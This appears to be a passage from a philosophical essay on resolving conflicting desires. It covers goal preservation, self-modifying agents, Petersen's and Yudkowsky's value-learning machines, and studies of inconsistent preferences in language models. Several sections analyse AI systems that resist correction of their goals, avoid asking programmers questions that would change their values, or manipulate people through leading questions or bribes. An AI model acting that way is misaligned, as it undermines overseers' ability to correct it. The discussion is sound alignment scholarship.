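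We can check whether an edit resolves a conflict by asking what would have happened if the other desire had been the mistaken one. When Helen learned about the sheep, she gained a reason to give up the orchard that didn't apply to the wilderness. The drug would work equally well on either desire, so its success doesn't show that she kept the right one.

This matters only if one of the desires could be mistaken. If a man likes both chocolate and fitting into his old suits, neither desire is mistaken, and deleting one leaves no question about which was right. Nora's conflict is different because it is between two beliefs about what she ought to do. If she deleted her belief that every child's interests deserve equal weight, along with every feeling that supported it, she would be consistent. But if the belief was true, she would still be wronging other people's children, and would be less likely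 to notice.

On a view like Street's, what matters depends on a person's own values, so Nora's edit might change what she has reason to do. But she still has to use the values she has now, including her belief in equality, to decide whether to make the edit.

An agent can also edit a desire after reasoning about it. If Brandt's reminders convinced someone that dogs are mostly harmless but she still feared them, she could delete the fear, carrying out a decision she had reached on other grounds. Helen could do the same if she had concluded that her wish for an orchard was a mistake but the wish persisted.

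Carlsmith is happy for other people to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons directly. He admits that people who do not believe in objective morality have trouble saying why argument is better, since they cannot say that it leads to the moral truth. He thinks they can still care about how the change happens, and about whether the person agreed to it, understood it and was free to refuse. Helen's drug would pass the last three tests, but it would not help her find out whether she was deleting the right desire.

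### Protecting two goals at once

A well-known argument holds that agents will usually resist changes to their desires, so Helen may be less free to delete hers than she has seemed so far. Omohundro (2008) made the argument, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives a short version. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it keeps them, because it will then keep working towards them. It therefore has a reason now to stop anyone, including itself, from changing them. The argument does not cover goals that the agent wants only as means, which it should revise whenever it learns something relevant.

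Bostrom avoids calling this tendency a drive, because the agent need not feel any urge. He compares it to filing a tax return, which most people do to avoid trouble and not because they have a drive to do it. He also lists several exceptions:

- An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others check that it had, so that they would trust it in a deal.
- Others might care what its goals are, which could give it a reason to please or frustrate them.
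- It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming someone whom compassion moves.
- Part of its goals might take up more memory or computing power than it was worth, if the situations where it mattered were very unlikely.

The third exception could apply to Helen. If she wanted, for its own sake, to be undivided, she would have a reason to delete one of her two wishes. Otherwise, the argument for goal preservation applies equally to both wishes and gives her no reason to drop one rather than the other. If she judges only by her wish for wilderness, she should protect that wish and delete her wish for an orchard, because it will lead her to plant trees. If she judges only by her wish for an orchard, she should do the reverse.

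Bostrom suggests that keeping the same goals could be a key part of survival for software agents, which might copy themselves and swap memories. As Velleman reads him, Frankfurt makes a similar claim about people, that some concerns are so central that a person who abandoned them would no longer exist. Velleman objects that Agamemnon still existed after sacrificing the daughter he loved, since his wife later murdered him. If Velleman is right, Helen would survive deleting either wish, and would have to live in the valley that resulted.

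### Helen's valley in numbers

Helen's choice is easier if she can weigh one wish against the other. Suppose she gives a weight of 0.6 to wilderness and 0.4 to the orchard, and the first few fields of each matter more to her than the last few. A simple way to represent this is to score each goal by the square root of its share of the valley. A goal then scores 1 if it gets all 13 fields, and about 0.71 if it gets half. Helen's total score is:

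0.6 × √(share left wild) + 0.4 × √(share planted)

The best division is in proportion to the squares of the weights, 0.36 to 0.16, which is 9 fields to 4.

| What Helen does | Fields wild | Fields planted | Score by her present weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both wishes | 9 | 4 | 0.72 |
| Deletes the wish for an orchard | 13 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Deletes the wish for wilderness | 0 | 13 | 0.40 |
| Merges them into one wish for 9 wild fields and 4 planted ones | 9 | 4 | 0.72 |

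By her present values, deleting one of her two wishes can never be better than keeping both, unless the conflict itself makes things worse. If leaving all 13 fields wild were the best plan, she could do that without deleting either wish.

The conflict might well lower Helen's score. Suppose she keeps planting trees and pulling them up again, and this reduces her score by a quarter, from 0.72 to 0.54. Deleting the wish for an orchard would then be an improvement, as it would be whenever wavering lowers her score by more than about 17 per cent. But merging would be better still, because she would stop wavering and keep her score of 0.72.

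Merging also has a risk. If a blight made it impossible to grow fruit, Helen with her original weights would let the whole valley go wild and score 0.60. With the merged wish, she would keep replanting four fields and score only 0.50 by her original weights. She could avoid this by adopting the whole formula as her single goal, but that would amount to keeping both wishes without wavering between them.

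With these weights, Helen's preferences between valleys are perfectly consistent, although she can never fulfil both aims completely. Deciding what to do is harder if she has the two wishes but no weights. She could toss a coin to decide which wish to delete. Each wish would then have an even chance of scoring 1 or 0, which is 0.5 on average. If she planted four fields instead, wilderness would score 0.83 and the orchard 0.55, both better than with the coin. The same is true of any division that gives each at least four fields. Her two wishes therefore give her a good reason not to delete one at random, but they do not determine how many fields, from four to nine, she should leave wild.

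### Which desires judge the result

Deleting the orchard scores 0.60 because Helen judges the result by her current weights. After the drug, she would care only about wilderness and have only wilderness, so she would give the same valley a score of 1. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show how much it matters which weights are used. In their model, an agent acts on the world at each step and can also choose its utility function, or rule for scoring outcomes, for the next step. It earns between 0 and 1 at each step, and later steps count for less. They compare three kinds of agent, and Helen could be any of them.

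| Kind of agent | Judges the future by | Foresees that it will act on its changed desires | Score Helen expects if she deletes the orchard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The desires it will have then | Makes no difference to the result | 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present desires | No | 0.72 |
| Realistic | Its present desires | Yes | 0.60 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt a utility function that gives every outcome the highest score. They imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and discovers that it can also type a command to rewrite its goal. It makes itself satisfied with everything, and then has no reason to play well. A hedonistic Helen would go further than deleting the orchard. She could make herself want the valley to be however it happened to be, and never plant or protect anything again.

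The ignorant agent assumes it will keep acting as it does now, whatever it changes. An ignorant Helen would expect to keep planting four fields after taking the drug, so she would see no difference between taking it and not taking it, and might take it by accident.

Realistic agents make only harmless changes to themselves, such as rewriting their code to run faster. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts by choosing perfectly, every later version of it will also choose perfectly by the original utility function. A realistic chess player would leave its goal alone because it would foresee that changing the goal would make it lose games.

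This supports Omohundro's claim about goal preservation, but only for agents that judge by their present desires and can predict what editing will do to them. The proof also assumes that the agent has a single utility function, which already ranks every outcome, so it applies to Helen when she gives her two wishes weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but not when she has no way to weigh them.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that realistic agents have drawbacks. A realistic agent given the wrong goal would resist correction. If it was supposed to learn what to value by changing its utility function, it would want to modify itself to stop learning. For the same reason, it might refuse to start seeking reflective equilibrium if it expected the process to change its final goals.

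People often seem happy to let their final goals change. Bostrom suggests that this may be because they don't know exactly what their goals are and want to be able to revise their beliefs about them. If Helen is unsure how much the orchard matters to her, she has a good reason to spend a summer among fruit trees, even though she may come back with different views. She has much less reason to take the drug, because it would change what she wanted without teaching her anything.

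### Small errors that grow

The proof about realistic agents also assumes that they always choose the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) find in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that small errors of choice can lead to very large losses later on.

Suppose an agent counts each step 99 per cent as much as the one before, so that the most it can score from any step onward is 100. Suppose also that, judged from the start, its choices lose it at most 0.1 in total. A loss 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of its full size at the start, so the agent can stay within this limit and still accept a change that will do serious damage by then. The loss from step *t* onward can be as large as 0.1 divided by 0.99 to the power *t* − 1. After 500 steps, the agent could be losing 15 of the 100 points then available, and after about 690 steps,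 all of them.

An agent that always chooses the option it judges best is much safer, even if its knowledge is faulty. Tětek and colleagues consider agents with slightly wrong utility functions, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or too little concern for the distant future. These flaws cause some loss, but the ability to edit themselves does not make the loss grow over time, because the agents never turn themselves into agents that would do worse by their own standards.

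These are worst cases, not predictions. Tětek and colleagues assume the agent can make any change to itself at any time and nobody corrects it. Someone who really cared less about later steps would also have little to complain about, since by their measure the agent never loses more than 0.1. But anyone who wants an agent to keep its values for centuries should worry about small, careless edits. An agent that deleted a desire whenever two clashed would have many chances to make such edits.

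Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes giving AI systems goals about how their other goals may change. One kind of metagoal would make a system's main goals stabilise, which he compares to reflective equilibrium, and another would let them change only gradually. For the first kind, he uses a theorem about rules that bring any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Applying such a rule repeatedly leads to the same point from any starting point.

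For example, Helen might adopt a rule that moves the weight she gives to wilderness halfway towards 0.5 every year. Her weight would go from 0.6 to 0.55, then 0.525, and so on. Someone who started at 0.9 and followed the same rule would also approach 0.5. Their weights would converge because of the rule, and whoever chose the rule also chose 0.5 as the endpoint. Goertzel only sketches his proofs, and a designer would still have to show that a real system's revisions bring different goals closer together in this way.

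Helen could also give herself a chance to change her mind. If she disowns the wish for an orchard and leaves the valley wild, she will still feel the wish from time to time and can reconsider. If she deletes the wish, she could keep a second drug that would bring it back. But as Jordan points out, being able to reverse a change does not mean that the changed person will want to. Without the wish, Helen would have no reason of her own to take the second drug.

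## Machines designed to work out what to value

Helen can change her wishes only by relying on other wishes she already has, but someone who builds a machine can leave its final goal unfinished and make working out the rest part of its task. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects AI systems to face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them, so designers may be unable to finish the goal themselves.

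The philosopher Steve Petersen has argued that a machine with an unfinished goal, which has to make its own aims coherent, might become ethical without anyone telling it to. Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed giving a machine the explicit task of finding out what humanity would want, which would require it to deal with the inconsistencies in the values of everyone alive.

### An unfinished goal

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen replies to Bostrom's warning that a machine far cleverer than any human might try to make as many paperclips as possible, and use people as raw material. Petersen builds his reply mostly from claims that Bostrom accepts:

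1. Nobody can write out a complex final goal in full beforehand, so the machine has to learn the details.
2. It can learn them by looking for the version of its goal that best fits everything else it believes and wants.
3. A coherent agent's plans fit together over time, so the machine has to take its future selves into account.
4. For software, no sharp line separates a future self from a copy or a descendant, or any of these from the people who built the machine.
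5. The machine will therefore try to make its goal cohere with its makers' goals and then with everyone's, which is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen argues convincingly that a simple-sounding goal leaves a lot open. He asks whether staples count as paperclips, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether a clip still counts when there is no paper left and no one to use it. If paperclips have to be useful, the machine is much less dangerous.

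But an unfinished goal does not force a machine to learn anything. Kay cannot rank the beach against the painting course, and she need not lose anything by leaving them unranked. A machine whose goal did not specify whether staples count as paperclips could make ordinary paperclips, which count on any interpretation, and never investigate whether staples do. It would need to settle what counts only if it had to choose between, say, a million ordinary clips and a billion tiny ones.

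### Hume's dilemma

A machine can learn which means to use by checking whether they serve a further goal. For example, a machine designed to make paperclips can stop mining ore if mining does not lead to more paperclips. It cannot check a final goal this way, because a final goal does not serve a further one. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, that reason seems to come from a deeper goal, which was the real final goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, it has not learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after David Hume's view that beliefs cannot change what people want unless they already have some other desire.

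People do seem to acquire better final goals. Scrooge, for example, comes to value warmth and good cheer over money. "Happiness" is too vague to guide him until he decides what it consists of, so he has done more than find a better means to a happiness he always wanted. Petersen draws on specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning makes vague ends more precise. He thinks overall coherence can be the standard for specifying ends, because it is demanding enough to influence reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. For example, it rules out a goal that both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres, and a goal of making clips from a material the machine believes does not exist.

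This is a plausible account of Scrooge, but Petersen's examples show only that coherence can rule out versions of a goal. The machine could stop requiring tiny clips or stop forbidding them. Petersen says it would need tiebreakers, and the simulations of reflective equilibrium suggest it would need them often.

Bostrom avoids the dilemma in a different way. He imagines a machine whose final goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The goal never changes, but the machine revises its beliefs about what those values are as it learns more about the writer. It assigns each possible utility function a probability of being the right one and acts on the weighted average. If it thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the envelope described a wild valley and a 40 per cent chance that it described an orchard, it would divide Helen's 13 fields much as she does.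 Unlike Helen, it would stop compromising once it learned which one the envelope described.

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, observes that the real final goal of such a machine seems to be the test it uses to recognise the right utility function. This makes Bostrom's design easier to understand than learning by coherence, but nothing leads the machine towards ethics except what the writer put in the envelope, so it would learn to want suffering if Caligula had written it.

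### From future selves to everyone

Petersen illustrates incoherence over time with Hortense, who makes plans on Monday that she will overturn on Tuesday. Bostrom's argument for goal preservation implies that a capable machine should avoid such conflict with its future selves. But if a machine can copy itself, it may be unclear which future agents are itself. Petersen follows Bostrom in grouping such agents by the goals they carry forward, into what Bostrom calls a "teleological thread".

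Petersen then extends the argument from the machine's successors to its makers. The machine points its successors towards its goals, just as its makers pointed it towards theirs, so it should treat their goals as highly relevant to its own. It can work out why people want paperclips, and so will aim to make useful ones. Even if its maker was a mad scientist who wanted to turn everyone into paperclips to get revenge on her first boss, other people shaped her too, and Petersen thinks the machine would find no sharp line between her goals and theirs.

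The step from successors back to predecessors seems to be the weakest part of the argument. A machine has a reason to shape its successors, because they can bring about what it wants now, but it has no similar reason to serve its predecessors. A violinist may hope that her children will play after her, but she need not take up hunting because her parents raised her to hunt. Petersen could reply that the violinist already knows what she loves, whereas the machine is still finding out, so its makers' intentions are its best evidence. That is true if its goal is to make whatever its makers meant by paperclips. But then it respects their intentions because they made those intentions part of its goal, and the appeal to coherence adds little.

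Even if no sharp line separates a machine's future versions from other agents, it could care a great deal about its next version, a little about its makers, and hardly at all about a farmer on another continent. Michael Smith had similar trouble getting from Tom's concern for his future self to concern for other people. If the machine did consider everyone's goals, it would find that many conflict. Petersen expects it to seek coherence among them, but it could also achieve coherence by ignoring most of them.

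Petersen allows an exception for simple goals. Perhaps someone could describe a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and size, and build a superintelligence that only wanted more of them. It would have nothing to learn about its goal, and "we would still be in serious trouble". He is inclined to think that such a mind may be impossible, but he does not rely on this.

Petersen estimates about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical. He gives a low figure because the argument needs several plausible claims to be true together. Five independent claims, each 80 per cent likely, would all be true about 33 per cent of the time. The steps from the machine to its makers, and from its makers to everyone, both seem much less than 80 per cent likely, so even 30 per cent looks too high. In his 2020 paper, Petersen called the earlier argument the best comfort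 he could come up with, and admitted that it was "pretty cold".

*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) discusses two other reasons for expecting a superintelligence to have good goals. One is that intelligence and moral reasoning may depend on each other. The other is that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who recognises them. The first reason alone would not be enough, because a machine could be very good at predicting what ethical people would conclude and use this ability only to deceive them.

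### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a machine should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". The machine would predict this for everyone alive and look for wishes that agree. The proposal does not rely on the machine becoming ethical by itself.

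Some of these predictions are easy. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, the machine gives him box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says he wants to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky does not count the killing as something Fred wants. This resolves Fred's inconsistency in favour of the person he wishes he were, much as David Lewis asked what people want to want.

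Growing up together matters because people do not form their values alone. Someone who thought for 50 years in a padded cell might reach conclusions she would never have reached among friends and critics.

Yudkowsky's machine is like an ideal adviser for a whole species, but it does not trust all its predictions equally. He describes three reasons for caution:

- **Spread:** the machine cannot predict which of several things the person would want.
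- **Muddle:** the person's wishes contradict each other. For example, someone might not want a banana if she got one, but complain if she did not.
- **Distance:** the wish would be hard to explain to the person as she is now.

The machine does not have to make everyone consistent, because it gives muddled wishes less influence. If Nora were still torn between equality and partiality after the extra thought, her views on piano lessons would count for little, but her wish for sick children to get treatment would count in full.

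The machine also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

### Three groups on an island

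Yudkowsky gives no formula for measuring agreement, but a simple one shows how the idea could work. Suppose an island's population is 60 per cent farmers, 30 per cent fishers and 10 per cent monks. Each group gets a score from –10 to 10 for how strongly its members would want something after extrapolation, reduced for spread, muddle and distance. The machine averages the scores, weighted by population. It brings something about if the average is at least 5, and prevents it if the average is –3 or lower.

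| Proposal | Farmers | Fishers | Monks | Average | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure a fever | 9 | 8 | 6 | 8.4 | Cures it |
| Fish with dynamite | –2 | –6 | –5 | –3.5 | Prevents it |
| Dam the river | 1 | 0 | –9 | –0.3 | Holds back |
| Replace all festivals with one | 6 | –7 | 0 | 1.5 | Holds back |

Extrapolation changes the result for dynamite. At present the fishers would score it at 5, because they do not know that it will kill the reef. The average would then be –0.2, and the machine would leave them alone. Once the machine takes account of what the fishers would want if they knew that dynamite would kill the reef, the islanders agree.

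The dam is like a case of Yudkowsky's in which the strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity can outweigh the weak, muddled wish of 60 per cent. The festival is different because both sides feel strongly. Perhaps neither has made a mistake that more knowledge would correct, so the machine leaves the matter to them.

Holding back is not always neutral. If this is the last year anyone can build the dam, doing nothing gives the monks what they want. Yudkowsky wants the machine to keep options open while people make up their minds, but it cannot do that for every question.

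A majority might also agree on something terrible. Suppose the farmers and fishers would both give a score of 7 to a rule that let them create conscious servants and hurt them, while the monks would give it –10. The average is 5.3, so the machine would adopt the rule. The servants would not exist yet, so the machine would not count their wishes. Yudkowsky accepts that something like this is "a real possibility" if 80 per cent of people turn out to be selfish. He refuses to prevent it with a list of rights because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong. Instead, he suggests that the result might be shown, before the machine acts, to someone who could switch it off but not change it.

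A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds another safeguard. The machine would also work out what the project's contributors would want, and let them veto the result. If they did, it would start again, leaving out any part of anyone's values that would lead to disregard for everyone else if given unchecked power. This would probably protect the servants, but it would give the contributors a power that other people lack.

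Yudkowsky was unsure about the details from the start. Before publishing, he decided his rules about agreement might not belong in the machine's initial instructions, because they could make it too hard to improve the method later. He wanted the first version mainly to ask people what should replace it.

### When wishes do not agree

Yudkowsky thinks that if people's extrapolated wishes have nothing in common, the machine should report that humanity does not want anything in the relevant sense and then stop, rather than force an agreement. He would let the designers try a few reasonable definitions of what people want, but not search through many until they found one they liked.

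He expected a good deal of agreement because many disputes rest on factual mistakes, and because hostile wishes cancel out while kind ones add up. Two enemies each want the other to lose, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wanted everyone to do well. This gives some hope of settling feuds, but well-meaning people can still disagree about what doing well means. Huemer and Parfit both wanted the best outcome for everyone but disagreed about whether 131 billion drab lives would be better than a million excellent ones.

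Arbital distinguishes the wish not to be turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone should share, from opinions about pizza toppings, on which people can differ without the machine interfering. It discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Its suggestions for this case would also work for Jay and his three jobs. A machine could give him the job he would pick with all three on offer, or the one he would enjoy most, or let him choose while making sure none of the workplaces was dangerous. It could also predict what he would ask for after learning that his preferences were circular. If his request depended on how someone explained the circle to him, the machine could use one of the other methods instead.

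The machine can help Jay without making him consistent. But the methods may lead to different jobs, and someone still has to choose between them.

### Stopping in a bad place

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised two problems for machines that work out their own values. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, he points out that people looking for reflective equilibrium stop when they no longer want to change anything. At that point, they are judging their values by those same values. These may be very unlike the values they started with, and we can be sure only that they are stable.

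Mistakes make this worse. Armstrong gives the example of someone trying to reconcile preserving human cultures with individual freedom. This is hard but becomes easy if she drops one of the two, and she is then unlikely to take it up again. Suppose each round of reflection has a 1 per cent chance of accidentally removing any given value, and a lost value never returns. After 100 rounds, a value has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Someone who began with 20 values would have about seven left on average, and might find them much easier to reconcile.

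A reader suggested that reflection should never make a person's morality less complex. Armstrong replied that he had once proposed something similar, requiring the result to be about as complex as human values. This would prevent some of the damage, but another reader pointed out that simplifying a morality can improve it. For example, someone who has one set of moral rules for her own race and another for everyone else would do well to end up with a single set.

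Yudkowsky's design offers some protection, because it gives less weight to distant wishes and may let a person check the result. But that person could not easily tell a moral disaster from moral progress. As Yudkowsky says, an American from 1800 would have found much of the year 2000 shocking.

### When a machine avoids the answer

Armstrong's other objection is that a machine already has values while it is learning new ones, and these may give it a reason to interfere with the learning. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) imagines an agent that is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and gives each answer a probability of 50 per cent. It can either bake one cake or kill three people, and it can also ask its programmers which is right.

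If the agent does not ask, it will kill three people, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it has an even chance of baking one cake or killing three people. Under its present mixed values, these outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5, or 1 on average, so it decides not to ask.

The designers can correct this by making the agent judge each outcome by the values it would have after hearing the answer. One cake would then be worth 1 if cakes were right, and three deaths would be worth 3 if killing were right. Asking is worth 2 on average, so the agent asks.

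But suppose the agent can predict that the programmers will say cakes are right. Asking will then lead to one cake, worth 1, while remaining ignorant is still worth 1.5, so the agent again avoids asking, even though it knows what the answer would be. If it could instead make three cakes but kill only one person, it would have a strong incentive to ask.

Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. If an agent can predict what it will come to value, it should value that already. An agent that expected to hear "cakes" would value cakes before asking, so it would have nothing to gain from staying ignorant. The rule has to hold given any fact the agent might learn, because otherwise the agent could avoid learning something like "the right option is the difficult one". Armstrong admits it is unclear how to build an agent that follows the rule.

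He also describes an agent that does not care whether its goal changes. Suppose it expects to score 10 if it keeps its present goal and 4 by the standards of a new one. When the programmers replace the goal, they also add 6 points to its score, so it gains nothing by resisting or seeking the change. This would make the agent easier to correct, but it would have no incentive to learn better values or to protect the mechanism for changing them. It would also sacrifice anything it would later value for a tiny gain now.

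This is a serious problem for Petersen's machine. It might have a reason not to think about its makers' intentions if it expected that doing so would limit it to useful paperclips, when it could make far more useless ones. Petersen discusses a related risk he calls "thinkful wishing". People sometimes decide that they never wanted what they cannot have, and a machine that could revise its goals might likewise come to prefer whatever was easiest to achieve.

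Yudkowsky's machine is safer if its goal refers to the people alive when it starts, because nothing it does later can change what they would have wanted. But if it learned what they would have wanted mainly by questioning people, it would need Armstrong's rule or something like it. As Armstrong notes, a clever agent could ask leading questions, question people when they were tired, or bribe them.

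### Whether people would come to agree

Both proposals work better if reflection brings people's values together. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that reflection probably would not bring them close enough. Forethought assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and asks whether most people with power would come to see what makes those futures good and want to bring them about.

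People today widely agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support a new hospital. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to put people in a state of near-permanent bliss with hardly any desires left, and the second would be appalled. Forethought also points out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Like two people who have each walked only ten metres from the same spot but may be very far apart after 100 miles, their moral views may diverge much more as they reflect further.

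Superintelligent advisers would correct factual mistakes and obvious errors of reasoning. They could also show each person where millions of years of reflection would lead her. But people would still start from different values and prefer different ways of reflecting. Even two people who had become utilitarians would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best, including some that nobody has ever had. People would also have to decide how to resolve their own inconsistencies, and whether to care about consistency at all.

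If there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants, they might lead people to the same view. But Forethought thinks these truths would probably seem strange, and that people might refuse to act on them or avoid learning about them. If there are no such truths, it is hard to see why people with different starting values would reach exactly the same view.

This is a strong case against expecting full agreement, but Yudkowsky's proposal can work with partial agreement. He guessed that people would want the machine to provide emergency help and leave the rest of the future to them. The islanders can agree on curing the fever without sharing a view of the perfect life. But Forethought's argument suggests that they would agree on less as their power grew, because once they had cured such diseases, they would be left with questions like the festival.

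### Bargaining instead of agreeing

Forethought is more hopeful about trade between people with different values. Suppose one group wants a pleasant, ordinary utopia in our galaxy, and another wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second could take every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted.

Groups can also share resources. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, and each controls half the resources. If they act separately, each gets 50 per cent of what it could get with all the resources. If beings who are both blissful and wise take a quarter more resources to support than beings who are only one or the other, the groups can pool their resources and each get 80 per cent. Two groups that want as much worship as possible for different gods can't gain by pooling in this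 way, although their values look more alike.

Bargaining may give people a reason to resolve an inconsistency, though it does not require them to, because a group with circular preferences like Jay's could lose a great deal to negotiators who understood it perfectly.

Threats are a more serious danger. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to torture them unless a person who does care hands over her resources. If suffering counts for more than happiness, the harm could outweigh the gains from trade even if people rarely carried out such threats.

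The outcome also depends on what happens if the talks fail. Under one procedure Bostrom suggested for settling moral disagreements, each party then gets a chance of becoming dictator in proportion to its size. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1 per cent of people are like Caligula and would create a hell for everyone else. For the other 99 per cent, this hell is 100 times as bad as their own heaven is good, so the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 – 0.01 × 100 = –0.01 to them. They would do slightly better to give the Caligulas everything in return for a promise not to create the hell. Yudkowsky calls this more than enough reason to reject the procedure. He adds that his own proposal was probably never a good one for ordinary humans to attempt.

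Forethought concludes that partial agreement combined with trade is the most promising route to a very good future, but that threats, concentrated power or bad voting rules could block it. William MacAskill, who worked on Forethought's essay, now expects that if humanity survives, the future will be 5 to 10 per cent as good as it could be, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1 per cent.

### Working without a shared endpoint

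Some recent work on AI gives up the search for a single set of values behind people's disagreements. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects that Yudkowsky's proposal treats disagreements as errors, and asks instead how people who go on disagreeing can live together. The criticism is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky's machine would leave many disagreements alone, but it fits the islanders' festival well. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and aims to help many people and groups pursue different goals.

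*Position* (2026) proposes fixed requirements for AI systems, including accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. It argues that these help with almost any goal, so people can accept them without agreeing about what ultimately matters. Yudkowsky's machine would deceive us if it concluded that wiser people would approve of some well-meant deception, but a machine with a fixed requirement of honesty would not.

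These requirements would not protect the servants on the island. A machine could be accurate, honest and competent and still help the majority hurt them, as long as the rules allowed it. The designers could add a rule against hurting conscious beings, but they would then have to decide which beings are conscious and what counts as hurting them. The machine would keep to their answers even if every islander later thought they were wrong.

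## Trained language models: do their values become more consistent?

Petersen and Yudkowsky wrote about machines that nobody had built, but researchers can now question large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, thousands of times. These models learn to predict the next word in large amounts of text, and developers then train them further to behave as helpful assistants. Because developers have partly set the models' dispositions on purpose, the models offer some evidence on a question that philosophers mostly argue about using imagined cases. Nobody knows whether the models want things as people do. Researchers who discuss a model's preferences usually mean only a pattern in its choices.

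### Many values into one

*Value systematization* (Ngo 2023) offers one hypothesis about how the values of trained language models might become more consistent. An agent systematises its values when it comes to treat them as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Someone who starts with ordinary moral intuitions may come to care mainly about total welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. If she used to value honesty for its own sake, she may now value it only when it is useful, and lie when it is not.

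Such an agent has to balance simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for preserving its existing values. The simulated agent in the formal model of reflective equilibrium faced much the same trade-off. Ngo thinks training a neural network creates both pressures, because it favours simple patterns that apply widely but changes the network only in small steps.

When a simpler value replaces several others, it may be better or worse than they were. For example, a model that values obedience and human morality might come to value whatever people would want in ideal conditions, while one that values connecting emotionally with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over them.

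One reader of Ngo's essay asked why an agent would make this change itself. If it wants three things for their own sake and a simpler goal sums them up, it can use the simpler goal as a shortcut in planning and still want the original three. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to keep as they are. Someone might approve of pulling a lever to divert a trolley, object to pushing a man in front of it, and also think it makes no moral difference whether one kills with a lever or by hand. This person can't work out from these values what to do without thinking more about them, and thinking may change them.

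Ngo is right that vague rules give Nora a reason to make her values more definite, but they need not become simpler. Another reader suggested that she could add an exception whenever two rules clash, much as chess players add exceptions to their rules as they improve. Nora's compromise between public fairness and private partiality is one such exception. Ngo accepts that the hypothesis is very speculative. He also expects early advanced AI systems to simplify their values less than people do, because they have more room to store complicated ones.

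### Several rankings in one model

The newest measurements suggest that some models have more than one set of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven fairly small open-weight models. The models compared jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, American cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. Each topic had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs, and the models saw every pair in four wordings and both orders.

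Models often answer the same question differently when asked again, so a circle like Jay's could arise by chance. Chawla and colleagues therefore tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the answers. If it could, a model that picked A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 60 per cent of the time should pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

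The proposed explanation is that a model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them each time it answers. If a model followed Alice's, Bob's and Carol's rankings a third of the time each, it would have circular preferences like the company board's, choosing X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X two-thirds of the time each. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings usually predicted a model's choices on new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did.

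In the car dilemmas, a single ranking that protected children and pregnant women was enough to fit the answers of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers took the equivalent of nearly five rankings. People's answers were also mixed, with 59 per cent fitting a ranking that protected children and pregnant women and 26 per cent fitting one that put doctors and executives ahead of them.

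Someone who asks a model for advice usually gets one answer, so two people with the same question might get advice based on different rankings. A developer could make the model consistent by training it to use only one ranking, but would need a reason beyond the rankings to choose which one to keep.

A mixture of rankings doesn't explain every violation of the rule. Gemma 4 31B also broke it more than noise could explain, although the analysis found only one ranking in its answers about the car. Several models also had more than one ranking of cities by population, which is a question of fact, not values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third out of 50 in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Multiple rankings can therefore come from confusion about facts as well as from competing values.

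### Preferring a better version

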